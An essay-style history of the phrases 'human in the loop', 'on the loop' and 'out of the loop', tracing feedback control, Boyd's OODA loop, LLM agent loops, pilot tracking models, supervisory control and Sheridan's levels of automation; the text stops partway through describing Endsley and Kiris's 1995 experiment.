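# In, On and Out of the Loop: How the Terms Moved from Control Engineering and Weapons Policy to Software Agents

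## Three different things called a loop

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe a person's role in an automatic system. In the most common current use, a person in the loop has to do something before the machine acts, while a person on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts with no human input. People apply the phrases to autopilots, missile defences, medical software and programs that write code. The definitions vary from field to field, and "loop" can mean a circuit that corrects its own errors, the steps a person goes through in making a decision, or a program that repeats until a task is finished.

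From the 1940s control engineers described gunners, pilots and other operators as components of a circuit. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted this wording as automation spread. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, traces this usage through Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, Charles Billings's 1991 writing on pilots and automation, and a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris on poor "out-of-the-loop" performance. By 2012 the phrases had entered the dispute over autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, used them to classify weapons by what a human has to do. Governments discussed such weapons at the United Nations from 2014. The terms appeared in guidelines for artificial intelligence at the end of the 2010s, and makers of software agents adopted them in the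 2020s. Machine-learning researchers use the terms differently, for training in which people correct a model's answers to improve it. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop, but point out that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop measures what a system has produced, compares the measurement with a goal and uses the difference to correct what the system does next. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Peter Asaro describes it as a circle of causes in which an action A has an effect B, and B leads to a new action A′, calculated to make the next error smaller.

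A room thermostat is set to 20 °C, and its sensor reads 18 °C. Because the reading is below the setting, the controller switches on the heater, which warms the air around the sensor. When the reading reaches 20 °C, the controller switches the heater off, the room cools, and the cycle repeats. A plain on-off thermostat overshoots and undershoots a little each time. Better ones vary the heat in proportion to the difference between the reading and the setting.

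Engineers call this closed-loop control because the result travels back to the controller. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it burns from six to eight every morning whatever the temperature of the house. If somebody leaves a window open, the house stays cold. Open-loop control needs fewer parts and works well enough where conditions hardly change, but it can't correct an error because the controller receives no information about it.

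Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, puts the advantage of feedback into algebra. Let a motor multiply its input by $A$. Now take the motor's output, multiply it by $\lambda$, and subtract that from the original input $X$ before it reaches the motor. The result is

$$\text{output} = \frac{A}{1+\lambda A}\,X$$

and a small percentage change in $A$ changes the output by only $1/(1+\lambda A)$ as much. Say $A$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If a heavier load cuts $A$ by 10%, a motor without feedback loses 10% of its output, and the motor with feedback loses about 1%.

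Delay limits how hard a loop can correct. In one of Wiener's cases, the motor reproduces its input after a fixed delay. Each trip round the loop then multiplies the remaining error by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the feedback. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the error halves and changes sign each time, at 1 it swings back and forth forever, and above 1 it grows. Something similar can happen when a person adjusts the taps of a shower on a long pipe.

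### The decision cycle

A decision cycle is a repeated sequence of sensing, judging and acting. The best-known is the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, named for its four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. For example, a pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing and how the two are positioned relative to each other, chooses a turn, makes it, and looks again. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, rejects the popular interpretation that whoever completes the four steps faster wins.

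Boyd spoke of "operating inside" an opponent's OODA loop from the mid-1970s without writing down what the loop was. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Richards's website Slightly East of New, he was still describing a straight sequence of steps in 1989 and needed a sketch only in the early 1990s, when he was working on his last briefing. In that sketch, which appears in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, arrows run forward from observation through orientation and decision to action. Feedback lines run back to observation, which also takes in outside information and unfolding circumstances. Two more lines, labeled "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation, one to observation and one to action.

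Richards treats the link from orientation to action as the main path. He says that most of the time, people in a conflict should act directly from their understanding of the situation, without a separate decision. If so, a rule that puts a person at the "decide" step would miss most of the actions produced by the cycle as Boyd drew it.

Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, objects that armies don't go through the four steps in a circle. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to carry it out, so a full cycle ought to last 36 hours or more, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argues that they observe, orient and act continuously and decide only now and then. Richards accepts this as an objection to the four-step circle but holds that it doesn't apply to Boyd's own sketch. That seems right, but in the sketch orientation can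 set off an action at any moment, so there is no fixed order of steps to repeat.

### The agent loop

The newest of the loops is a few lines of code. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text and does nothing else. To get work out of it, programmers wrap it in a second program, which runs the tools that the model asks for (a command line, a web search) and returns the results to it. In outline:

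```
messages = [user_request]
repeat:
    reply = model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    if reply asks for no tool: return reply
    run each tool it asks for; add the results to messages
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent in these terms. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, and LlamaIndex's tutorial *Agent Loop* gives very similar pseudocode. Some programmers now define "agent" by the loop. Willison (2025) crowdsourced 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

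In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The model's first reply contains a request to run the tests, and the program returns output listing three failures. The second contains a request to read the code and the test file. On the third turn, the model edits the code and requests another test run, and all three tests pass. Its fourth reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends. In the bare loop, no person does anything between the user's request and the final answer. The number of turns has no limit by default, but a developer can limit turns or spending, and a limit of two turns would have stopped this agent before it edited anything.

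### Where a result really comes back

Wilson and colleagues use "loop" in the strict sense of a path that returns to its point of origin. The thermostat meets this definition because the heater warms the same sensor whose reading switched it on. The agent does too, because the program adds each tool result to the list of messages it sends to the model next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the engineers' language, describing agents as models that use tools "based on environmental feedback in a loop". Both systems fail without the return path. A thermostat with a dead sensor can't respond to the room's temperature, and a model that never receives the test output can't determine whether its edit worked.

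A thermostat finds how far it is from its target by subtracting one number from another. An agent usually has no such number, so the model has to estimate its progress from text, and the estimate can be wrong. A simple thermostat also keeps no record and never finishes, while an agent's messages accumulate from turn to turn. Bolin explains that when the messages pass a set length, Codex replaces them with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far.

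Of the three, only the feedback loop and the agent loop literally return a result to the start. Boyd's cycle is a harder case because he did draw feedback lines, and a pilot who turns will usually see what the turn did. But those lines stand for whatever people manage to notice. No mechanism delivers the result of an action to the next observation, and Storr's divisions go on observing whether or not they have acted. In the popular circle, the arrow from "act" back to "observe" shows only the order of the steps.

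The everyday phrase "keep me in the loop" has no return path either. The *American Heritage Idioms Dictionary* (2002), under *in the loop*, dates the expression to the 1970s and explains the loop as a circle of people among whom "information or responsibility circulates". Its definition covers both getting information and having a part in decisions. Vocabulary.com's entry *in the loop* starts from knowledge alone, with the example of someone who already knows about a surprise party, which doesn't give that person the power to cancel it. In ordinary use, a request to be kept in the loop is a request for news. A manager copied on every email about a project is in the loop, even if she has no right to change the plan. As Wilson and colleagues put it, the idiom carries an expectation that action will not normally be necessary, which makes it a poor guide to what a "human in the loop" can do about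 a machine.

### Five questions about any loop

Since the phrases leave so much open, it helps to put the same plain questions to every system that they describe:

1. What goes round the loop?
2. How fast does it go round?
3. Where does the person sit?
4. What can the person do?
5. What happens if the person does nothing?

In the loop of a thermostat with a person at the dial, information about temperature circulates. The sensor's reading determines an on-or-off signal to the heater, whose heat changes the next reading. One round takes minutes, mostly because rooms warm slowly.

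The person is outside that circuit and sets its goal. *A network of constant interactions and communications* (2010), an essay on cybernetics, uses the fact that a human being first sets the thermostat to distinguish first-order cybernetics, which treats the device by itself, from second-order cybernetics, which also includes the people who observe it and take part in it. This wider view includes a second loop with the person inside it. She feels cold, turns the dial up, waits, and feels warmer. That loop may take an hour, or she may touch the dial twice a year. Whether there is a "human in the loop" therefore depends on which loop the speaker means. Wiener's account of automatic steering at sea has even more layers. A quartermaster sets the course, a gyrocompass and the rudder hold the ship to it, and another feedback loop inside that one keeps the rudder at the right angle.

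She can change the target temperature or switch the heating off, but her only way to choose when the heater fires is to move the dial up and down, which is clumsy. The heater fires without her having to approve it.

If a homeowner does nothing, her thermostat keeps the last temperature she chose, for years if necessary. This depends entirely on the design. If the manufacturer changed the thermostat so that she had to press a button each time before the heater lit, the pipes might freeze when she went away for a week in January, even though the heater and the dial were the same. If the thermostat instead gave her one minute to object before lighting the heater, she could stop it only if she was at home and awake.

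## The human operator as a part of a control loop

A gunner who follows an aircraft by hand is inside the control circuit, unlike the homeowner who sets a thermostat. He sees how far his sight is off the target and turns a handle. The gun swings, the gap changes, and he turns the handle again. Nothing else in the circuit compares the direction of the gun with the position of the target, so if he lets go, the correcting stops. Engineers in the 1940s wanted to calculate how such a gun would perform, so they needed an equation that described how the gunner responded.

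### Gunners and pilots in equations

Aircraft designers had the same problem with pilots. According to *Adaptive and optimalizing behavior of the human operator in compensatory tracking* (McRuer, Krendel and Graham, 1964), people in the earliest days of aviation repeatedly suggested stabilising aircraft automatically because of the limits of human operators. Interest faded when human control turned out to be practical. But designers who relied on a pilot still had to find out whether the pilot and the aircraft would suit each other, and for decades they usually did this by building the aircraft and flying it.

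*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a survey for NATO's aerospace research group, quotes two early researchers, Crowley and Skan, who had called a mathematical treatment of controlled flight almost impossible because of "the adaptability of the pilot". An engineer might work out the rule by which a pilot gets the best performance from one aircraft, but the rule would no longer hold when the pilot moved to another aircraft and changed his methods to suit it, perhaps without noticing.

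McRuer and Krendel think that the lack of a theory of feedback was a bigger obstacle than the pilot's adaptability. By the early 1940s the theory was mature enough to use, and the war created a need for it because the new weapons worked only with human operators. In England the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied how a gun layer, the person who aims the gun, controlled a power-driven gun. He hoped that the layer's movements would be roughly proportional to the error, because then the equations for automatic following would also work for following by hand. Tustin split what the layer did into a part that a linear equation could predict and the rest, the "remnant", which later researchers treated as noise. Sobczyk and Phillips at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and Weiss at the Aberdeen Proving Ground independently made a similar assumption.

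The cover of the January 1954 issue of the Office of Naval Research's *Research Reviews* shows a gun director, a device for aiming guns. The caption describes the device and the man behind it as one of the Navy's many "man-machine systems".

### The operator as a simple amplifier

Later that year, Birmingham and Taylor of the US Naval Research Laboratory published *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), an influential argument about what the operator's job in such a system should be. The paper started from the adaptability that had troubled Crowley and Skan. Engineers describe a component by its transfer function, the rule that relates its output to its input. A motor's transfer function stays much the same in a different machine, but a human operator changes his own to suit the task.

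Birmingham and Taylor considered the operator's adaptability a great boon to designers, since the operator will make the most of any control system, however inadequate. It also means that a test with a skilled operator can hide a bad design, and that an equation that describes a person's behaviour in one loop is invalid for the same person in another.

They proposed simplifying the task because the evidence suggested that, at least for short periods, operators with simpler tasks respond more precisely and vary less. The designer should therefore arrange the machinery so that the human need act only as a simple amplifier, a component that multiplies its input by a constant. An operator who sees twice the error then only has to push the lever twice as far.

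Few machines are naturally this easy to control. If a stick speeds up or slows down a spacecraft's rotation, a pilot turning to a new angle has to anticipate, pushing the stick one way and then the other before he gets there. Birmingham and Taylor described two techniques for shifting this work from the operator to the equipment. "Unburdening" has the mechanism do calculations that the operator would otherwise do. For example, a gun that keeps turning at the rate the gunner has set saves him from cranking it to follow a steadily moving target. "Quickening" changes the display to show the operator early where his present control movement is taking the machine, so that he can respond in simple proportion to what he sees.

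According to *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), a history and critique of the loop terms, Birmingham wanted mechanical components to replace humans wherever feasible. But if a system needed a person anyway to monitor it for safety, Birmingham thought that person should also take over the job of any component he could outperform. The early literature therefore contained two roles for the human, component and monitor. Anderson and Fort conclude that Birmingham and Taylor saw these roles as completely separable and used "in the loop" to refer to the component. On that reading, a person who only monitored the system for danger was not in the loop, even if he was responsible for safety.

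### The crossover model

Duane McRuer and his colleagues accepted that the operator adapts and looked for something that stays the same as he does. Their report for the US Air Force, *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965), names the pilot's "enormously adaptive nature" as the difficulty. The 1974 survey demonstrates their solution with a small experiment.

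A professional instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only the error, the gap between a randomly wandering target signal and the output of a machine. He held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and tried to keep the error at zero. An analogue computer simulated the machine, so the researchers could change how it responded to the stick and compare what the pilot did. The data for the case in which the stick sets position came from a different, relatively untrained person.

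| What the stick controlled | What the operator did with the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Added it up over time | 0.18 s |
| Speed | Multiplied it by a constant | 0.14 s |
| Speed, after a lag | Combined the error with its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | Responded to its rate of change | 0.43 s |
| A machine that runs away by itself | Multiplied it by a constant | 0.07 s |

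The pattern in the delays McRuer and Krendel measured supports Birmingham and Taylor. When the stick set the speed, the pilot could act as a simple amplifier, and his response came 0.14 seconds after the error. The delay tripled when the stick set the acceleration and he had to anticipate. They found the delays by sliding one recorded trace along another until they overlapped, which they admit is an "eyeball" method, and nearly all the figures come from one pilot.

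The operator's behaviour was different in almost every row, but each time it made up for what the machine did. A machine whose speed follows the stick already adds up its input over time, since a constant push produces a steadily growing displacement. The pilot only had to scale the error. A machine whose position follows the stick adds nothing up, so the operator did the adding. With acceleration control, the machine adds up twice, and the pilot cancelled one of the two by responding to the rate of change. In each of these cases the human and the machine together added up the error once, after a delay. McRuer and Krendel write this as the crossover model:

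$$Y_p\,Y_c = \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega}$$

Here $Y_p$ is the transfer function of the pilot and $Y_c$ that of the machine he controls, while $\omega$ is the frequency at which the error swings back and forth, in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). On the right, dividing by $j\omega$ represents the adding up, $e^{-j\omega\tau}$ is a pure delay of $\tau$ seconds, and $\omega_c$ sets the strength of the response. The same rule in terms of time is

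$$\text{speed of the output now} = \omega_c \times (\text{error } \tau \text{ seconds ago})$$

If $\omega_c$ is 3 and $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds, a one-degree gap between gun and target makes the gun turn at three degrees per second after a 0.3-second delay.

The equation has no separate term for the human. In their textbook chapter on the human operator, Jagacinski and Flach conclude that researchers are more likely to find something constant in the human and environment together than in the human alone. Crowley and Skan were right that no single equation fits the pilot, but a designer who knows the machine can predict roughly how a trained pilot will adapt to it.

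### How much delay the loop can stand

The model is named after the crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, at which an oscillating error produces a combined response from human and machine that is the same size as the error. When the error oscillates slowly, the response is larger than the error, and the output follows the target closely. When it oscillates fast, the response is smaller than the error, and the loop corrects very little.

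The response also lags behind the error. Adding up the error creates a lag of a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, at any frequency. The operator's delay adds a further $57.3\,\omega\tau$ degrees, which grows with frequency because 0.3 seconds is a larger share of a shorter cycle. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or 180°, the correction is reversed, and the operator pushes the gun left when it has already swung too far left.

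The phase margin is the amount of lag still to spare at the crossover frequency:

$$\text{phase margin} = 180^\circ - 90^\circ - 57.3^\circ\,\omega_c\tau = 90^\circ - 57.3^\circ\,\omega_c\tau$$

According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a control loop should be designed to respond strongly so that it corrects errors quickly, but its response must become weaker than the error before the lag reaches 180°.

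At a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s, one full swing lasts about 2.1 seconds. An operator delay of 0.3 seconds uses up about 52° of phase and leaves a phase margin of about 38°. The loop is stable, so any swing set off by a disturbance dies away. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the margin is about 4° and swings hardly die away at all. At about 0.52 seconds, a quarter of the 2.1-second cycle, the margin is zero and the output swings back and forth indefinitely. With any longer delay, the swings grow. Adding less than a quarter of a second to the 0.3-second delay is therefore enough to make a usable loop unstable, even if the operator is just as attentive and makes the same corrections.

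A real pilot wouldn't keep making the same corrections while the aircraft swung about. He would respond more gently, which lowers the crossover frequency. At 1.5 rad/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds leaves a comfortable margin of about 47°, but he follows the target less accurately. McRuer and Krendel give an approximate formula for the cost, the "one-third law":

$$\frac{\text{mean square error}}{\text{mean square target movement}} \approx \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_c}\right)^2$$

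where $\omega_i$ is the highest frequency in the target's movement. For a target that wanders at up to 1 rad/s, the typical error is about 19% of the target's typical movement when the crossover frequency is 3, and about 38% when it is 1.5. Practice works in the other direction. As people train on a task their crossover frequency rises until it settles, and their errors shrink.

At the edge of stability, one full cycle lasts four times the operator's delay. Somebody who took ten seconds to respond to each error therefore could not stabilise this kind of loop if its crossover frequency were higher than one cycle every 40 seconds. That might be fast enough to steer a slow industrial process, but not an aircraft.

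If the operator does nothing, the result depends on the machine. When the stick sets the speed and he centres it, the output stays where it is while the target moves away. When the stick sets the acceleration, the output keeps moving at its last speed. The runaway machine in the experiment is the most demanding, because without correction any deviation doubles about every 0.35 seconds. The operator makes every correction himself, since none of these machines proposes an action and waits for his approval, or takes over if he stops.

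The crossover model describes only how practised operators behave when they give their full attention to one task under steady conditions. MathWorks, which sells engineering software that includes a version of the model, warns that this version is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for sudden jumps in the input. McRuer and Krendel use a different model for such jumps. They also list influences that change the results from one session to the next, including fatigue, motivation, vibration and the experimenter's instructions.

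McRuer and Krendel treat the pilot as a component, but they insist that he is in control in every sense. He chooses which loops to close around the aircraft and how strongly to correct. They object to designs in which he is "an afterthought" who has to fit in somehow. Birmingham and Taylor hold that a good design demands as little of this skill as possible. The two views overlap, because McRuer and Krendel also recognize that a pilot who works hard to compensate for an aircraft that handles badly has less capacity left for the unexpected.

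### The words in print

Engineers described people as parts of loops for years before the first known printed use of "human in the loop". Anderson and Fort searched for the phrase by hand, mainly in the Internet Archive, which holds many technical reports that journal databases leave out. The closest phrase they found from the 1940s was "components in the loop", which doesn't refer to people, in a 1948 textbook on servomechanisms. A 1957 paper by Bennett came close with the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of an airborne navigation computer. He presented it at a conference in Washington whose theme was "Computers with deadlines to meet" (*Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference*, 1957).

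The first clear example of "human in the loop" that Anderson and Fort report is in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory progress report, in a note on target tracking by Birmingham and others. "Out of the loop" followed in 1963, when Joseph Shea, a manager of NASA's Apollo programme, mentioned "man out of the loop" in a paper on systems engineering for crewed spaceflight. Shea was discussing which tasks people do best and which are better left to automatic systems. He thought the argument about taking the man out was often about semantics, and offered his own slogan, "man optimized in the system".

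Anderson and Fort found no earlier uses than these, but they don't claim that either author coined the phrase. Shea called "man out of the loop" one of many catchphrases, so people must have been saying it before 1963. Anderson and Fort suspect that engineers were talking about humans in the loop as early as the mid-1940s. That is plausible given the work of Tustin and others on guns, but it is an inference, and another search could find an earlier use in print.

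By the mid-1960s the phrases could describe a choice between designs. Pedelty's 1965 review for NASA sorts systems by whether a human is in the loop. A 1966 paper describes a man being "mechanized out of the loop", meaning that a mechanism has taken over his function. At this stage, "out" referred to a change that a designer made to a job. The crossover model also has no position between in and out, since corrections either pass through a person or do not.

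### Simulation with a real person

The original sense survives in human-in-the-loop simulation, where a computer simulates the machine and a real person operates it. The instructor pilot's experiment had this form. The computer calculates how the simulated aircraft responds to the stick and updates the display, and the pilot sees the change and moves the stick again. Because the pilot's delays are real, the simulation has to run in real time. If the computer took an extra 0.2 seconds to update the screen, it would reduce the phase margin just as a slower pilot would.

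The alternative is to replace the pilot with an equation too. A computer can then run thousands of flights overnight, but the results are only as good as the equation. In the TU Delft thesis *Objective Evaluation of Human Manual Control Adaptation Boundaries Using a Cybernetic Approach*, Lu needed both human and simulated operators to establish how far a machine's behaviour can change before the person controlling it adapts. Human-in-the-loop experiments are limited in length, and Lu argues that they can't cover a wide range of frequencies without data from a simulated operator.

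Anderson and Fort find the term used in 1988 for simulations in which people act in real time. By 1995 the purpose had widened, and a paper on "man-in-the-loop" military simulations treated the person as a trainee. Other writers used the phrase more loosely. In 1979 it covered a person who chose settings for a program that turned graphs into equations, because the computer could not yet choose them efficiently. In 1985 it covered a hidden operator in a seemingly automatic system, and by 1993 some authors used it for any human involvement.

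Control engineers kept the narrower meaning. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, a later study of the same tracking task, lists two things that "human-in-the-loop operation" introduces and automatic control lacks: a substantial and varying time delay, and changes in how people respond as they trade performance against effort.

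## Supervisory control and the operator who is out of the loop

An operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm on the Moon sees the result about 2.6 seconds later, because radio signals take that long to go there and back. This delay in the loop is too long for her to steer the arm the way a gunner aims a gun.

In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, an article in IEEE Spectrum (1967), William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT describe what operators tend to do instead. They make a move without feedback, wait one full delay for the picture to catch up, and then make the next move. This is accurate and reliable, but every move costs a wait:

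$$\text{completion time} \approx \text{time spent moving} + (\text{number of moves} \times \text{delay})$$

Suppose a job takes 20 moves of three seconds each. It lasts a minute with no delay and a little under two minutes on the Moon, which Ferrell and Sheridan think might be tolerable. For Mars they give a minimum delay of 188 seconds, but that looks like the one-way signal time when the planet is closest. The real wait for each move would then be over six minutes, and the job would take more than two hours.

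The operator can't shorten the delay, but she can wait less often. If the arm could carry out four moves in a row by itself, she would need five commands instead of 20, and the job on Mars would take about half an hour. The arm would then need sensors and a computer to detect and correct its own errors during those moves.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

Ferrell and Sheridan therefore divide control into two levels, an arrangement they call supervisory control. A computer next to the arm reads the sensors, drives the motors and makes the routine decisions. The operator sets a series of subgoals from time to time, adjusts the machine's settings and makes the decisions that the computer can't.

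Sensor readings and motor commands circulate continually in the inner loop, which stays entirely at the remote site, so the distance to Earth can't destabilise it. Subgoals and reports circulate in the outer loop, which passes through the operator and takes as long as the subgoal takes to complete. The article also includes a third loop, in which a computer on the operator's side simulates the distant arm and immediately shows her the probable effect of her command.

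An aircraft's autopilot and a ship's automatic steering divide the work in the same way, but with the operator on board. The pilot sets a heading, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces whenever the aircraft drifts off it. If the pilot then does nothing, the aircraft holds that heading, even past the point where the pilot should have turned.

Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a system called SUPERMAN, in which the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handles the well-defined ones. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator places the mechanical hand on the nut and starts a stored program. The hand grips the nut, makes half a turn and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a set limit, the nut is still on the thread, so the hand lets go, returns to its starting position and repeats the cycle. Otherwise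 the program ends. The program runs without her input, but she can interrupt it at any time by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

As with the thermostat, whether the operator is in the loop depends on which loop the speaker means. Engineers of the 1960s could have said that the mechanism had put her out of the loop, because it had taken over the turning and pulling. But Wilson and colleagues, who use the term strictly, reproduce a drawing by Sheridan and his co-authors in which a circuit of sensors and actuators extends to a human supervisor, and they label it a real human-in-the-loop system. Both descriptions are right, because the computer closes the fast loop without her while she closes the slow one.

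A roboticist might ask why anyone should keep the slow loop at all. Ferrell and Sheridan's answer is that a fully independent robot would need the same goals and abilities as its supervisor whenever nobody could define the task in advance. They also show how much work a small amount of supervision saves. In their example, a pair of jaws on a flat surface has to move block A to a new place without hitting a wall or block B. With ten positions in each direction for the jaws and both blocks, and jaws that can be open or closed, there are

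$$(2 \times 10 \times 10) \times (10 \times 10) \times (10 \times 10) = 2{,}000{,}000$$

possible arrangements for a computer to search. If the operator says "move B out of the way, then move A", the computer can solve two separate problems, each with only 20,000 arrangements. She has supplied one sentence of strategy, and the computer does the rest.

They expected direct control to be fastest with a short delay, and thought the operator should leave more to the machine as the delay grew. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested a system with three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control and found an advantage both with a three-second delay and without one. Delay was the original reason for supervisory control, but not the only one. A computer beside the arm can also react to a slipping object sooner than a person can, wherever the person is. Roboticists still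 use the idea. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter (Niemeyer, 2016), places direct control and supervisory control at opposite ends of a range.

Signs of trouble also appeared in one of the earliest experiments, which S. G. McCandlish ran and Ferrell and Sheridan report. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer and had people move a block from one hole to another. After many hours of practice, they could hand parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole, to automatic routines. The screen went dark while a routine ran unless the operator called up the display. At first the routines did not reduce the number of commands, and people did worse at the parts they still controlled by hand. They seemed to use the help to make the task easier rather than to improve their score. When a routine had faults, they kept calling up the display to check that the routine was still working.

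### Who proposes, who approves and who can veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms, listed ten levels of automation. They run from a person who does everything except the final execution to a computer that does everything. The last column of the table below follows from the definitions of the levels.

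| Level | Who proposes | Who decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person, who then hands the job to the computer to carry out | No action |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The person | No action |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | The person, who need not follow the suggestion | No action |
| 4 | The computer selects one action | The person, who may or may not do it | No action |
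| 5 | The computer selects one action | The person approves, and the computer carries it out | No action |
| 6 | The computer selects one action and announces it | The computer, unless the person stops it in time | The computer acts |
| 7 | The computer | The computer, which always reports afterwards | The computer acts |
| 8 | The computer | The computer, which reports only if the person asks | The computer acts |
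| 9 | The computer | The computer, which also decides whether to report | The computer acts |
| 10 | The computer | The computer, which decides whether to do the job at all and whether to report it | The computer acts if it has decided to |

Up to level 4 the computer takes over more and more of the proposing, and at level 5 it also does the work once the person agrees. From level 7 to level 9 the computer has already acted, so the person's power over the action stays the same and only how much he finds out changes. The list therefore measures control at the lower levels and information near the top, and Wilson and colleagues warn that people confuse the two when they talk about loops.

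The biggest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6. Suppose the computer controlling an underwater arm has decided to close a valve. At both levels it shows this decision to the operator. At level 5 the valve stays open until she presses a button, while at level 6 it closes unless she presses one. If she is away from the screen, or the cable to the surface has failed, only the level 6 system closes the valve.

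Suppose the computer proposes 1,000 actions, including 20 mistakes spread evenly through the day. The operator reviews 900 in time and catches every mistake among them. Of the 100 she misses, 98 are correct and two are wrong. At level 5, the computer carries out no mistakes, but 98 useful actions happen late or not at all. At level 6, it carries out all the useful actions and two mistakes. If a mistake would flood a compartment, level 5 is clearly better. If the proposed actions are emergency measures, such as shutting a leaking valve, missing 98 of them could be much worse than carrying out two wrong ones.

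The calculation makes level 5 look better than it is, because it assumes that the operator examines each proposal before she approves it. If she presses the button every time without reading the screen, all 20 mistakes go through, since the approval step only requires her to press it.

In the loop terms that later writers used, the operator at level 5 is "in" the loop because the machine needs her approval, and the operator at level 6 is "on" the loop because she can only stop it. The same distinction separates weapons that wait for an operator's order from those that an operator supervises. But "on the loop" also covers a person who supervises a machine in continuous operation and may first learn of an action by watching it happen, whereas the computer at level 6 announces each action in advance. In the 1978 list, the human at level 6 hears about the action in plenty of time to stop it,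 but when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the levels in 2000, they gave the human only a restricted time to veto it.

### Management by consent and by exception

Aviation had its own names for the two arrangements. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings of NASA described a range of ways to divide work between pilots and aircraft, from flying by hand to fully autonomous operation. Under management by consent, the automation may propose an action but can't carry it out until the pilot agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot objects.

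Suppose a flight computer calculates that the aircraft should start descending in two minutes. If the pilots manage by consent, the computer displays the new path and the aircraft stays at its present altitude until one of them accepts it. If they manage by exception, the aircraft will descend on schedule, and a pilot who knows about a delay at the airport has two minutes to stop the descent. These arrangements correspond closely to levels 5 and 6, although Billings was considering how a crew runs a whole flight, not only single commands.

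Billings also included management by delegation, which falls between hand flying and consent. The pilot decides to hold a height or turn to a heading and tells the autopilot to do it, so he has nothing to approve or veto. This is ordinary supervisory control, but it is hard to classify as "in" or "on" the loop because the pilot must act to start the manoeuvre and then only watches.

Wilson and colleagues point out that management by consent requires the pilot to take part, and therefore to have some awareness of what is going on. This is an advantage even when there is no mistake to catch. A pilot who has to accept each change of course is told about all of them, while one who can let changes through by not objecting may not notice any. Still, a pilot may press "accept" while thinking about something else, which raises the question of what happens to people's knowledge of a system when a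 machine does more of the work.

### From a design to a condition of the operator

In the 1960s, a person was out of the loop because a designer had replaced them with a mechanism. From the 1980s onwards, human-factors researchers used the phrase for a problem affecting people who still had a job in the system. In slides from 2000, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of their surroundings, defines the "out-of-the-loop performance problem" as difficulty in staying aware of the state of the automation and the state of the system. Operators with this problem are slow to detect a failure and to understand what has failed.

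One of the accidents she lists is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At a normal approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times as fast as they intended. If this explanation is right, the fast loop worked correctly, because the autopilot accurately followed the number it had. By the design-based definition, the pilots were in the slow loop, since one of them had entered the number, but they had lost track of what it meant.

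Experimenters had already tested whether people notice a machine's failures sooner when controlling it than when watching it. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1979), Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel used a tracking task much like the ones in the last section. Participants sometimes did the tracking themselves and sometimes watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the machine abruptly began to respond differently to its controls, and the participants had to report the change. They detected these failures better when they were in control, and the advantage grew when they had a second task.

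This result could easily have gone the other way. A person moving the stick can feel when the machine doesn't respond as he intended, which an observer can't. But the adaptability that Birmingham and Taylor admired also lets him compensate for a fault without realising it, so the error on the screen barely grows and the fault stays hidden. An autopilot that keeps correcting in the old way makes the fault more visible.

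Ephrath and Young's *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (1981) describes a case with the opposite result. In simulated landing approaches, pilots detected failures better while an autopilot flew, which the paper attributes to the workload of flying by hand. Controlling a system seems to help people notice its faults as long as the task doesn't take all their attention. The title also uses "man in the loop" in its old sense, to mean the pilot who is flying rather than the one who is monitoring.

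### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

The study that did most to fix the newer meaning had no stick in it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task in which they had to choose a route. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation, helped them to a greater or lesser extent:

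- With manual control, the person decided without help.
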